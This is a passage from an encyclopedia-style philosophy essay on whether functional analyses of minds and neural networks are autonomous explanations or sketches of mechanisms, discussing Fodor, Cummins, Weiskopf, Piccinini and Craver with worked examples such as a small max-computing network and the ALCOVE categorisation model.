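# Functional Analysis and Mechanism: Do Functional Explanations of Minds and Neural Networks Stand on Their Own?

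## What functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are

A functional analysis explains a complex system's ability by breaking it into simpler abilities and showing how exercising these in an organised way amounts to the original one. A mechanistic explanation names the system's parts, describes what each part does, and shows how their organisation produces the ability. For example, a psychologist who says that people remember a phone number by storing the digits, rehearsing them and reading them back has given a functional analysis, and can do so without knowing which nerve cells store the digits. A neuroscientist who traces this ability to particular cells and the signals between them has given a mechanistic explanation.

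Philosophers disagree about how functional analyses relate to mechanistic explanations. Some think functional analyses are complete explanations that don't require knowledge of a system's parts, while others think they are incomplete mechanistic explanations. According to Aliya Rumana's *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (2025), the received view in the philosophy of psychology is that cognitive psychologists explain by functional analysis, while the received view in the philosophy of neuroscience is that neuroscientists explain by describing mechanisms. The dispute began over minds and brains and now extends to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, whose parts are far easier to inspect than a brain's.

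### The valve lifter and the camshaft

In *Explanations in Psychology* (1965), the philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated the difference between functional and mechanistic explanation with a car engine. The engine's valves must open at the right moment to let fuel into the cylinder, and anything that opens them is a "valve lifter". A camshaft is a rotating metal shaft with raised lobes that open the valves by pushing on the tappets, small pieces that pass the motion on. Fodor writes that "from a functional point of view, a camshaft is a valve lifter", and a mechanistic account adds how the camshaft lifts the valves. An engine that opened its valves with electromagnets would have valve lifters but no camshaft, a case of what philosophers call multiple realization.

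Fodor thought that "valve lifter" and "camshaft" answer different questions, and that it is a confusion to look for the valve lifter among the engine's parts as something in addition to the camshaft. We can ask what a camshaft consists of, and the answer will mention steel. But when "valve lifter" names only a job, he thought it makes no sense to ask what a valve lifter consists of, because "functions do not have parts". This difference is easy to miss in ordinary language because many words name both a job and a device. "Mousetrap" does, which is why people can talk of building a better one. So does "speech centre", which identifies a region of the brain by its supposed psychological role.

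Fodor thought that drives, motives and strategies are related to the nervous system as a valve lifter is related to a camshaft. Someone who traces a signal through the nerves will not find a motive, just as someone who traces the forces through an engine will not find a valve lifter in addition to the camshaft. But he wrote that neither the functional nor the mechanistic account of the engine is adequate without the other, and he held that a complete psychological explanation has to include both kinds of account.

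### Explaining an ability by simpler abilities

The standard definition of functional analysis comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). Cummins starts from capacities, which are facts about what a thing would do in given circumstances. Sugar's capacity to dissolve, for example, is the fact that it would dissolve if put in water. He distinguishes two strategies for explaining a capacity. The first is to bring it under a general law. Some objects, for instance, rise when released under water because they weigh less than the water they displace. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes them up with a force equal to the weight of the displaced water, so the net force points upwards. This law applies to everything in water, and the rising objects are special only in their low density.

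The other strategy is to analyse the capacity into other capacities, of the system or its components, whose "programmed manifestation" amounts to the original capacity. Cummins calls the manifestation "programmed" only in the sense that a flow chart could set out its organisation. His clearest example is a production line. The line can make a finished product because each station can perform one limited task, and performing the tasks in the right order results in the product. The explanation depends on what each station can do and on its place in the order, so it stays the same whether a worker or a machine performs the task.

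For Cummins, a worker's function on the line is whichever of the worker's abilities we use to explain the line's output. The worker may also be able to whistle or play chess, but those abilities don't help explain the output. Functions are therefore relative to an analysis. The heart both pumps and makes noise, but only its pumping figures in the usual account of how blood carries food and oxygen round the body, which is why it sounds right to say that the heart functions as a pump and wrong to say that it functions as a noise-maker.

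This threatens to make functions too easy to ascribe, since someone could always analyse the sound of the circulatory system into the sounds of its parts. Cummins accepts that such an analysis differs from a serious one in degree. He proposes that an analysis is more valuable the simpler the analysing capacities are than the analysed capacity, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more their organisation contributes to the explanation. Analysing the circulatory system's sound explains little because the sounds of the parts are much like the sound of the whole. An account of how a device that can only store ones and zeros solves logic problems meets all three criteria well, and Cummins thought this was why the method appealed to cognitive psychologists.

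The simpler capacities need not belong to parts of the system. Cummins describes someone who knows nothing about cooking but bakes a cake by following a recipe whose instructions require no special skill. The whole cook does the stirring and pouring, and the recipe contains nothing about the cook's organs. Cummins gave more analyses of this kind in a 1983 book, and the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf retells one in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011). If you stare at a bright shape and then look at a wall, an afterimage seems to lie on the wall, and it seems to shrink as you walk towards the wall. Cummins analyses this into the abilities to detect an object, to register its distance and the size of its image on the retina, and to calculate its size from the two. As you approach the wall, the retinal image stays the same size while the distance falls, so the calculated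 size falls too. These abilities all belong to the person, and the analysis leaves open what in the brain underlies them.

### Mechanisms

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the account of mechanisms that philosophers most often start from, which is drawn from neurobiology and molecular biology. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they bring about regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition. Entities are the things that act, and activities are what they do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, the first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the narrow gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities.

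The third element, organisation, covers where the entities are, how they are shaped and oriented, and the order, rate and duration of what they do. If the two cells lay far apart, diffusion would not carry the signal. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a clock with a pile of sand. Swapping two grains doesn't change the pile's weight, but a clock stops if two of its parts are swapped.

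Later writers have loosened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a "minimal" version that many now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. This version drops the word "regular", so something that works only once can count as a mechanism.

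A mechanistic explanation has to stop at some level of detail. Machamer and colleagues observe that each field has a level at which its members stop looking for further parts. Molecular biologists, for example, usually stop at molecules and ions rather than going down to quantum physics. At whatever level it stops, the explanation must be continuous, stating how each stage leads to the next.

Both kinds of explanation therefore show how organised activities together make up something the system does. According to Rumana, many philosophers think a mechanistic explanation includes the objects that take part in these activities, while a functional analysis abstracts away from them. Structural detail consists of facts about the objects themselves, such as what they are, where they are and how they connect. For example, "something stores the digits" belongs to a functional analysis, while the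 identity and wiring of the cells that store them are structural detail.

### How much is filled in, and how well supported

Few published accounts of a mechanism are complete, and philosophers grade the incomplete ones on two scales that are easy to confuse.

The first scale measures how much of the mechanism a description contains. Machamer and colleagues distinguish a schema from a sketch. A schema is an abstract description whose blanks scientists know how to fill. In "DNA makes RNA makes protein", for example, a biologist can replace the nouns with known molecules and each "makes" with known chemistry. A sketch has blanks in place of some parts or activities, and no one yet knows how to fill them. Carl Craver, one of those colleagues, later placed these on a line from sketch through schema to an ideally complete model, which leaves out nothing relevant. Weiskopf, reporting this version,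 lists words that often mark a blank, such as "control", "regulate" and "process". These words sound like activities but give little information about what happens.

The second scale measures how well the evidence supports a model. It runs from how-possibly models, which describe a way the system might work, through how-plausibly models, to how-actually models, which describe the way it does work. Weiskopf points out that being true is not enough to make a model how-actually, because one of several rival guesses may happen to be true before there is good evidence for it.

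An example that Machamer and colleagues take from the history of biology shows that the two scales are distinct, since one model can be more complete than another but less accurate. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It correctly showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the work took place. But a protein is a chain of amino acids in a definite order, and the diagram was a sketch because it included nothing that could put them in order. In 1954 James Watson drew a scheme that filled this gap. He proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, that each shape fit its own kind of amino acid, and that neighbouring amino acids then bonded to form the chain. The scheme included an entity and an activity that could have ordered the amino acids, and it fit the evidence of the time. But it was a how-possibly model, and it turned out to be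 wrong. Biologists soon found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, was very similar in species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly account for such different proteins.

Functional analyses can move along the scale of evidence. In Weiskopf's example, a psychologist may guess that a child does division by copying numbers, multiplying and adding, and can then look for separate evidence that the child has each of these skills and uses them. The guess may fail, or it may become the best-supported account of how the child divides. It is much less clear where such an analysis belongs on the scale of completeness. If it describes a mechanism, it is a sketch, since it leaves out the parts. If it was never meant to describe a mechanism, leaving out the parts doesn't make it incomplete.

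### Marr's three levels

Much of the discussion borrows its vocabulary from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which to describe a system that processes information. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes them, the first gives the mathematical function the system computes, the second the algorithm it uses, and the third the hardware that carries out the algorithm. In adding two whole numbers, for example, the problem is to get from any two numbers to their sum. One algorithm is to add column by column from the right and carry; another is to count up from the first number. The hardware may be a brain with a pencil, or a box of gears. Marr held that the description of the problem does not depend on details of the hardware, but other writers have since denied that anyone can judge that description without looking at the lower levels.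 Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same system, unlike the levels in a mechanism, which relate a whole to its parts, such as a cell to its molecules.

### One network, three descriptions

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of many small, similar steps, which are carried out by units. A unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations vary with the network's input.

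A training program sets a network's weights, rather than a programmer. It starts with arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, changes every weight a little to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers of a large language model can therefore look up any of its billions of weights and still not know what steps it takes to reach an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the weights and activations. They often look for circuits, which are sets of units or larger components that, together with the connections between them, carry out some identifiable part of what the network does. To check a proposed circuit, they may switch off or change some of its activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

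A network with two inputs (x and y), three units in the middle (A, B and C) and one output is small enough to describe in full. Its weights are set by hand to keep the numbers simple. Unit A has weight 1 on x and −1 on y. Unit B has weight 0 on x and 1 on y, and unit C has 0 on x and −1 on y. Each of these units adds up its weighted inputs and turns a negative total into zero. The output unit adds the activations of A and B, subtracts that of C, and leaves the total as it is.

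| Inputs (x, y) | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 4, 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| −2, −5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −2 |

The behavioural description of this network is that it outputs the larger of two numbers, which leaves out its internal workings. The algorithmic description adds the steps in between. The network subtracts the second number from the first, replaces the difference with zero if it is negative, and adds the result to the second number. The weight-level description is the list of units, weights and connections above, together with the activations in the table.

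All three are true of the network, and none follows from the one before it. Another network could output the larger number by a different algorithm, adding half the sum of the two numbers to half the distance between them. The same algorithm can also be implemented with different weights. If we double both weights of unit A and halve the weight from A to the output, the network still computes the excess and adds it on.

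The algorithmic description is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense. It explains the capacity to pick out the larger number by the simpler capacities to subtract, to cut off at zero and to add. The bare list of weights is not yet a mechanistic explanation because, as Fodor argued about brains, an account of the circuitry alone leaves out what the circuitry does. A mechanistic explanation would combine the two by showing which units carry out which steps. Unit A computes the excess. Unit B carries the second number to the output when it is positive, and unit C does so when it is negative. Two units are needed because each outputs zero when its total is negative. The algorithmic description doesn't include this division of labour, and finding it in a network with billions of weights can take researchers months. For both minds and networks, the question is whether a correct account of what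 a system does, or of the steps by which it does it, is already an explanation or only a placeholder until someone finds the parts.

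## The case that functional explanation is autonomous

Philosophers who call functional explanation autonomous think that a correct account of the steps by which a system does something already explains how the system does it. Jerry Fodor, Robert Cummins and Daniel Weiskopf all hold versions of this view, but their starting points and conclusions differ.

### Fodor on laws and their physical realizers

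In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued against reductivism, the view that every science will eventually reduce to physics. A special science is any science other than basic physics, such as economics, geology or psychology. Fodor agreed with reductivists that every event these sciences study is a physical event, but he denied that these sciences' laws must therefore correspond to laws of physics.

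Suppose economists have a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. To reduce this law to physics, a reductivist must find a physical kind P₁ such that, as a matter of law, an event is an S₁ exactly when it is a P₁, and a physical kind P₂ that matches S₂ in the same way. Philosophers call the laws linking S₁ to P₁ and S₂ to P₂ bridge laws. If physics also has a law that P₁ events bring about P₂ events, the economic law follows from that law and the bridge laws.

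In this argument, a kind is a class of things or events that appears in the laws of some science. Many things have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has laws about them as a group, so they are not a kind.

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, usually put as "bad money drives out good". If two coins buy the same amount but one contains more silver, people tend to spend the one with less silver and keep the other. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if physics had laws about exactly the things on that list. A bridge law would also have to cover every possible exchange, including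 those that never happen.

If economists instead dropped the economic kind and described only its physical realizers, they would have one statement about wampum, another about dollar bills, and so on. Each might hold without exception, but economists could no longer state the generalisation they had discovered about monetary exchanges as such.

A reductivist might answer that the separate statements together form one long law of physics, under which any event on the first list causes some event on the second. Fodor replied that joining two laws with "or" doesn't produce a third. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat. But it is not a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat, even though one of the effects follows whenever one of the causes occurs. He admitted that a reductivist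 could reject this, but would then need a new account of what a kind is.

Multiple realization also explains how the laws of psychology and economics can have exceptions even if, as Fodor assumed, the laws of basic physics have none. If each special-science kind matched a single physical kind, an exception to an economic law would require an exception in physics or in a bridge law. With many realizers it requires neither, because an unusual realizer of S₁ may lead to nothing that realizes S₂. Scientists who study the realizers can then explain what went wrong. Fodor thought this work important, because he took the point of reduction to be showing the physical mechanisms by which events come to conform to the laws of the special sciences.

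Fodor expected psychology to relate to neurology as economics relates to physics. Different brains, or one brain at different times, might reach the same psychological end by different neural means, and a computer might fit a psychological description without having neurons. Psychology would then exist because neurology lacks the kinds that psychologists need, and it would still exist if neurons were large and easy to watch. In 1974 Fodor wrote that nobody had firm data for more than a very rough match between types of psychological state and types of neural state. He did not think his reasons were conclusive, because scientists still have to find out how closely the two sciences' kinds match.

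In the best-known reply, Jaegwon Kim argued that if the realizers of a functional kind have different causal powers, learning something about some of them gives us no reason to expect it of the others. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) discusses the exchange in which Fodor defended his view against Kim. Rumana argues that multiple realization is a reason to leave out the parts when we explain a type of behaviour that many different systems share, but not when we explain why one person did one thing on one occasion, because then only that person's brain is involved.

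### Cummins on capacities that belong to the whole system

Cummins defends psychology on other grounds, because he doesn't think that laws explain. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), he points out that psychologists call most of their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, for example, people hear a consonant like the one the speaker's mouth appears to be making. Naming the effect doesn't tell us why they mishear, so the effect itself still needs explaining. On his view, psychologists mainly try to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language or planning. If he is right, Fodor showed only that psychology can have its own laws, not that it can have its own explanations.

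Cummins separates the functional analysis of a capacity from the componential analysis of a system, which divides the system into parts. The two coincide on a production line but not for a cook following a recipe, and Cummins thinks arithmetic is like cooking in this respect. Someone who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper multiplies 27 by 2 to get 54, multiplies 27 by 30 to get 810, and adds the results to get 864. These steps involve smaller ones, such as multiplying 2 by 7 and, in the tens column, adding 5 and 1. As far as anyone knows, no part of the person has the job of multiplying 2 by 7. Cummins concludes that functional analysis puts only "very indirect constraints" on how a system divides into parts. In his 1983 book, which Weiskopf quotes, he made the stronger claim that when all the simpler capacities belong to the whole system, the analysis seems to put no constraints on its parts.

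In his 1975 paper, Cummins gave a reason why a person and a machine might share an explanation. A bell and a synthesizer can make similar sounds, but they are unlikely to share an explanation, because we can explain how the bell makes its sound without appealing to a complex organisation of simpler capacities. Solving a logic problem, however, takes a long and intricate series of very simple operations. Cummins argued that the more an explanation relies on this organisation, the less it matters what carries out each operation. His argument doesn't depend on laws, and it would hold even if only one kind of thing had ever solved a logic problem.

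But Cummins also put a condition on functional analysis that his allies tend to mention less. A complete theory of a capacity must show how the system realizes it, so the analysis has to end in capacities that we can explain by examining the system itself. Until it does, he thinks, we have no reason to believe that we have analysed the capacity as it exists in this system. His position therefore gives more support to the claim that functional and componential analysis are different activities than to the claim that psychologists can do without componential analysis.

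### Three claims about independence

Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, and that adding the missing structural detail turns them into full mechanistic explanations. In a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini described the view they oppose as the claim that functional analysis is "distinct and autonomous from mechanistic explanation". Distinctness and autonomy are separate claims, and "autonomous" has at least two meanings.

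Distinctness is the claim that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are different kinds of explanation. It is false if, as Piccinini and Craver think, we can turn a functional analysis into a mechanistic explanation just by filling in missing details.

Autonomy can mean that neither psychology nor neuroscience directly constrains the other, so that facts about the brain would not restrict which functional analyses psychologists may accept. Piccinini and Craver attack autonomy in this sense, which is the hardest to defend. Multiplying in one's head by the pencil-and-paper method, for instance, requires holding on to intermediate results. If neurologists found a patient whose brain could no longer do this, they would have shown that the patient does not multiply in that way. Even Cummins allows "very indirect constraints."

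Autonomy can also mean that someone who knows nothing of the other science can still give a genuine explanation. Weiskopf defends this meaning in the blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* and the discussion below it. Autonomy in this sense still allows findings from the other science to constrain the explanation. For example, a historian can explain a bread riot by a failed harvest and the price of grain. Weather records might refute the explanation by showing that the summer was good, but if the explanation is correct, the historian has explained the riot without knowing what causes droughts.

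The claims are separable in other ways too. Someone could think that functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation but refuse to accept any example of it until scientists have found the parts, which is close to what Cummins's condition implies. Weiskopf also rejects what he calls methodological autonomy, the idea that psychology has its own privileged sources of evidence. He thinks the behaviourists were wrong about this, as are the cognitive psychologists who repeat it. In his view, brain scans and studies of brain damage can count for or against a psychological model. He treats the source of the evidence as a separate matter from whether the model explains.

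### A model of how people sort things into categories

Craver argues that an analysis like Cummins's, which names no parts, can only redescribe the ability it is meant to explain or offer a how-possibly model. Weiskopf (2011) replies that we can test and refine an analysis without naming parts. For example, two analyses of the ability to turn an object round in the mind's eye might disagree about whether people rotate the image two degrees at a time or five, or whether people rotate it before or after shifting it sideways. These are specific, competing claims, and evidence can favour one over the other.

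Most models in cognitive psychology do have components, however, and he is mainly concerned with these models. He describes them as models of the representations people use, the processes that transform those representations, and the limited resources, such as attention, that the processes draw on. One example is ALCOVE, a small network with a fixed order of processing, which the psychologist John Kruschke published in 1992 to explain how people judge what sort of thing they are looking at.

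The first layer has one node for each dimension on which things can differ, such as colour or size, and a thing's value on a dimension sets how active the node is. An attention gate for each dimension then scales it up or down according to how much it matters in the current task. The next layer has one node for each exemplar, a particular example that the person remembers. The more similar an exemplar is to the new thing, the more active its node is. The model treats similarity as closeness in a space with one axis for each dimension, and each gate in effect stretches or compresses its axis. The exemplar nodes pass their activity to category nodes, and the model's decision is the category whose node is most active.

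Suppose someone remembers one lemon and one lime. Colour runs from 0 (green) to 4 (yellow) and size from 0 (small) to 4 (large). The lemon has colour 4 and size 3, and the lime has colour 0 and size 1. The new fruit has colour 3 and size 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let distance be the sum of the differences in colour and size, each multiplied by its attention gate, and let an exemplar's activity halve with each unit of distance.

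| Gates (colour, size) | Distance to lemon | Distance to lime | Lemon's activity | Lime's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

With equal attention to both dimensions, the model favours neither category. If it gives size no attention, the lemon is four times as active as the lime, and the model classes the fruit as a lemon, though neither the fruit nor anything in memory has changed. This is how ALCOVE can explain why people class the same thing differently when they attend to different features. Weiskopf reports that researchers have compared it with many sets of human categorisation data, including data from tasks in which people must shift their attention to do well.

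Unlike Cummins's analyses of the cook and the shrinking afterimage, ALCOVE has distinct components, and its layers are ordered to represent a causal sequence in time, with earlier layers standing for earlier events in the person. It therefore looks like a description of a mechanism that leaves out the neurons. Weiskopf thinks the resemblance is misleading, because ALCOVE's components need not correspond to parts of the brain in the way that a mechanistic model's components must correspond to parts of a mechanism.

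### Components without matching parts

He describes three techniques by which psychologists put such components into their models. He calls the first reification, which means positing a stable object where there is none. Many models contain symbols that a process can store, copy, move and delete. Nothing in the brain seems to be a stable object of this kind, and whatever in the brain might carry a symbol is itself a process. Another example is a model of how people understand sentences, by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter. It includes a limited quantity, "activation", which the system divides among its tasks. There is no such substance in the brain. Just and Carpenter say it stands for a mixture that includes the action of neurotransmitters, the metabolic supply to the neurons and the state of their connections. Treating the mixture as one quantity still makes it easier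 to explain why people differ in how well they understand sentences, and why brain injury makes them worse at it.

In functional abstraction, modellers divide a system by the tasks it performs, even where the divisions cut across its anatomy. Weiskopf's example is JIM ("John and Irv's Model"), which John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992 to explain how people recognise an object from different angles. JIM has seven layers. It starts with the edges in a line drawing and uses them to find corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions. From these it works out the properties of simple solid shapes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and then how the shapes relate to each other, for example that one is above another. The last layers combine these results and identify the object.

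Weiskopf thinks JIM's layers are unlikely to match regions of the brain, even though the visual system also has a series of stages that respond to increasingly complex features. Several neural stages probably lie between finding edges and finding corners, and there may be no separate regions for corners, axes and filled areas. This mismatch would make the model false only if its layers were meant to represent brain regions. Similarly, the position of an attention gate in ALCOVE's diagram only marks the point in the process at which attention has its effect, and the brain need not have a part at a corresponding location.

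Fictionalization means adding a component that the modellers know to be unreal because the model needs it to work. JIM keeps track of which properties belong to which shape by making the cells that represent one shape fire at the same time. To synchronise these cells, Hummel and Biederman added "fast enabling links", which are separate from the connections by which the cells excite and inhibit one another. Signals cross these links at infinite speed, an assumption the modellers called "clearly incorrect". They expected to keep the links in later versions, so the links are not placeholders for real connections. Weiskopf holds that distant groups of neurons do fire in synchrony, so something does what the links do, but that it isn't a link or any other single thing.

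The strength of these cases depends partly on facts about the brain that were uncertain when Weiskopf wrote. He expected that JIM's layers would not match brain regions, but nobody had shown this. For SUSTAIN, a relative of ALCOVE that stores summaries of groups of examples, researchers had already proposed a partial match. They suggested that the hippocampus builds new summaries, the perirhinal cortex detects familiarity, and the prefrontal cortex directs storage and retrieval. Weiskopf answers that each of these regions has many other functions, and that the proposal leaves out the store of examples, probably because it is spread over much of the cortex. Both points are plausible, but they show only that the model's components lack neat, exclusive locations, not that they match no parts of the brain.

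### Real parts, sketches and redescriptions

Craver requires the components of an explanatory model to be real, and he gives four tests for a real part. It has a stable set of properties, several independent methods can detect it, researchers can intervene on it, and it exists under normal conditions, not only in illness or damage. Weiskopf argues that the components of cognitive models pass these tests, using ALCOVE's attention gates as his example. The gates have the stable property of stretching or compressing the dimensions on which people compare things. Their effects appear in how people categorise, how similar they judge things to be, and their mistakes about features they weren't attending to. Experimenters can change attention by rewarding correct answers, and disrupt it with distractions or harder tasks. Attention is also part of normal thinking.

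He concludes that Craver's tests apply to good explanations in general, not only mechanistic ones. Cummins could accept them, since he also requires separate evidence for each simpler capacity in an analysis. But attention is a favourable example. It is hard to see how anyone could detect or intervene on an infinitely fast link. In JIM's case, only the synchrony that the links stand for passes the tests, and a mechanist may reply that a component standing in for some unknown cause of synchrony is a placeholder.

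Weiskopf then considers the objection that these models are immature mechanistic models, which will become proper ones when the details arrive. He concedes that this will be true of some of them. Researchers may locate a model's components and find a pathway in the brain that matches its sequence of steps, in which case the model was a coarse description of a neural mechanism all along. He argues, though, that a model can explain even when this doesn't happen. Psychologists can always add detail to such a model, but it will be more functional detail, such as a more exact rule for how similarity falls with distance, and no amount of it will turn the model into a description of neurons.

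The philosopher Stuart Glennan takes almost the same view of these models but calls them mechanistic, since they list components and the causal relations among them. He allows that the parts of a cognitive mechanism may be widely spread and hard to locate. Weiskopf objects that the idea of a mechanism then loses its content. Mechanisms depend on spatial arrangement, as a heart depends on the position of its valves. If the store of examples counts as a part, the "mechanism" of categorisation might include large areas of the cortex that also belong to many other mechanisms, making it hard to tell where one mechanism stops and the next begins.

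Critics also object that a model which does not describe a system's parts only redescribes its behaviour. Craver's example of a description that fails to explain is the Hodgkin–Huxley equation, which relates the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane to the flow of ions through it. He holds that explanations should also help us control a system and show how it would behave if things were different. Weiskopf says that cognitive models do both. ALCOVE runs as a computer program, and researchers can give it new data, change its settings or damage it to see how its performance declines. But damaging the program shows only what the model predicts, and researchers need further evidence that people change in the same way. The experiments on attention give that kind of evidence, so Weiskopf's reply succeeds for models whose components experimenters can manipulate in people.

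The last objection is that if a model needn't match the brain's layout, anyone can find some strange mapping on which the brain carries it out. Weiskopf answers that models are also constrained by behavioural evidence and by the need to fit with other models. For example, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN differ on whether people store only single examples or summaries as well, and psychologists have argued over this mostly with behavioural evidence. Models of memory also have to fit with models of attention. Weiskopf deals only briefly with the large question of how far behaviour can decide between rival models.

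Cummins makes this charge harder to answer, because he allows that one system may carry out several programs at once. He thinks we may be able to interpret the same structure as following either of two grammars, without one interpretation undermining the other. Craver takes this to show that such analyses are only how-possibly models. Weiskopf replies that Cummins does distinguish grammars that a speaker's mind actually carries out from grammars that merely predict the same sentences, and that structural facts can help tell them apart. Cummins also claims that several grammars may remain even when we know all the structural facts, but this claim comes from his particular theory of meaning, and a defender of functional explanation can reject it.

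### What changed in 2017

Weiskopf answered Piccinini and Craver in a 2017 chapter, *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, where he distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Psychology has taxonomic autonomy if psychologists may divide up the mind in ways that match no other science's divisions. It has explanatory autonomy if their models are enough by themselves to explain psychological phenomena, even if there are other explanations.

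Weiskopf takes his example of taxonomic autonomy from Piccinini and Craver. Beliefs and desires play different roles in guiding action. A brain might distinguish them by storing them separately, or by storing them together and marking each one as a belief or a desire. Weiskopf takes this to show that a psychological distinction is only loosely tied to its physical basis.

Weiskopf's main reason for calling cognitive models non-mechanistic also changes. In 2011 it was that their components can be reified, abstract or fictional. In 2017 it is that space doesn't matter in them. In a drawing of a synapse, the width of the gap and the position of the structures represent real widths and positions. In Alan Baddeley's diagram of working memory, the system that holds information while we use it, the lengths of the arrows don't represent anything. Weiskopf borrows Herbert Simon's idea that we can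 identify the groups within a system by "who interacts with whom" rather than by physical closeness. A central bank affects an economy by lending, selling securities and setting interest rates, and we can understand this without asking where the money market is.

Weiskopf treats cognitive and mechanistic models as members of one class, componential causal explanations. Both explain by describing components and what they cause, but mechanistic models also describe how the components are physically arranged. Whether the two kinds are distinct then depends on how we define a mechanism. Piccinini and Craver allow a part to be "so distributed and diffuse as to defy tidy structural description". Weiskopf objects that on this definition it is no longer clear which complex physical systems, if any, are not mechanisms. The disagreement about distinctness is therefore partly about words, but the one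 about explanatory autonomy is not, because people who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether a model that leaves out neurons explains anything.

Weiskopf now concedes that most current cognitive models, and perhaps all of them, are sketchy. But there are two ways to improve a model. Psychologists can stay at the same level and fill in a box by working out what it computes, in what steps and on what sort of representation. Or researchers can go down a level and explain how neurons carry out those steps. Weiskopf argues that the sketch view requires the first way always to fall short, and he sees no reason to believe that it does. The second way answers a new question, which the original explanation doesn't have to answer. A stone explains why a window broke even if we don't trace the stone's history back to the Big Bang. He adds that if a model were a sketch until someone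 had explained each of its components, neuroscientists' models would be sketches too, since they also stop well above fundamental physics.

The chapter also gives a better account of what makes a component real. Weiskopf borrows the philosopher John Campbell's idea of a control variable, something we can change systematically to make large and specific differences to an outcome, like a dial on a control panel. His test case is the phonological loop, the part of Baddeley's model that holds speech sounds briefly and refreshes them by silent rehearsal. People find it harder to recall a list of similar-sounding words, such as "man, cat, map, cab, can", than a list like "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", but similarity of meaning makes no such difference. They do much worse if they have to keep repeating a word aloud while holding a list in memory. When they read the list instead of hearing it, repeating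 a word also removes the effect of similar sounds, as expected if rehearsal turns written words into sounds. People also remember written digits less well while speech in an unfamiliar language is playing than in silence or with white noise.

These experiments manipulate people, so they are stronger evidence than changes to a program. They show that something with the loop's properties affects memory, but not what that thing is in the brain. On Weiskopf's view, an explanation of the recall errors doesn't need that information.

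In the discussion below his blog post, Piccinini answered that a model can leave out spatial relations and still be mechanistic, since all models leave things out, though it is sketchier than one that includes them. Weiskopf replied that a sketch lacks something it should have. He said psychological models are meant to describe the mind's functional design, so it is a mistake to judge them by a standard they weren't meant to meet. He compared the mind with water, which physicists treat as a continuous fluid when they study waves and as a collection of particles when they study diffusion, without either model being an unfinished version of the other. Another commenter objected that modellers can't simply decide which facts are relevant, since they could then protect any model from its rivals by declaring that it was only meant to explain what it already explains.

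## The case that functional analyses are mechanism sketches

Piccinini and Craver think that psychologists describe the same mechanisms as neuroscientists but leave out some of the structural detail. Their claim covers explanations of capacities, such as recognising a face or understanding speech, but not explanations that cite an earlier cause, as when we explain a shout by an insult.

Piccinini and Craver argue mainly against distinctness, because they expect that refuting it would also refute autonomy. *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation* (De Vivo 2016) reports their reasoning that if functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation, it cannot be autonomous from mechanistic explanation. The two would then directly constrain each other. Piccinini and Craver think everyone in the dispute accepts a weaker, indirect constraint, that some physical thing must carry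 out the functions.

### Tasks, states and boxes

Piccinini and Craver distinguish three forms of functional analysis and argue separately that each one is a sketch.

A task analysis breaks a capacity into simpler capacities, as Cummins does with cooking and multiplication. A capacity can usually be broken down in many ways. Someone can work out 27 times 32 by adding 54 and 810, or by doubling 27 five times (54, 108, 216, 432, 864). Both are correct ways to divide up the task, but at most one describes what a particular person did on a particular occasion. Piccinini and Craver argue that something in the person must make that description the right one. If a simpler capacity helps to explain the larger one, then specific components, or specific configurations of components, must exercise it. Without this link, they write, the simpler capacities may be "arbitrary partitions of the system's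 capacities". They conclude that a task analysis is either "an elliptical form of mechanistic explanation or it is no explanation at all".

They use the word "configurations" to answer Cummins, who pointed out that no part of a person has the job of multiplying 2 by 7. The same parts may carry out different steps by working together in different ways. But this answer also weakens the conclusion, because it shows only that each step must happen somehow in the person, not that the analysis describes the person's parts.

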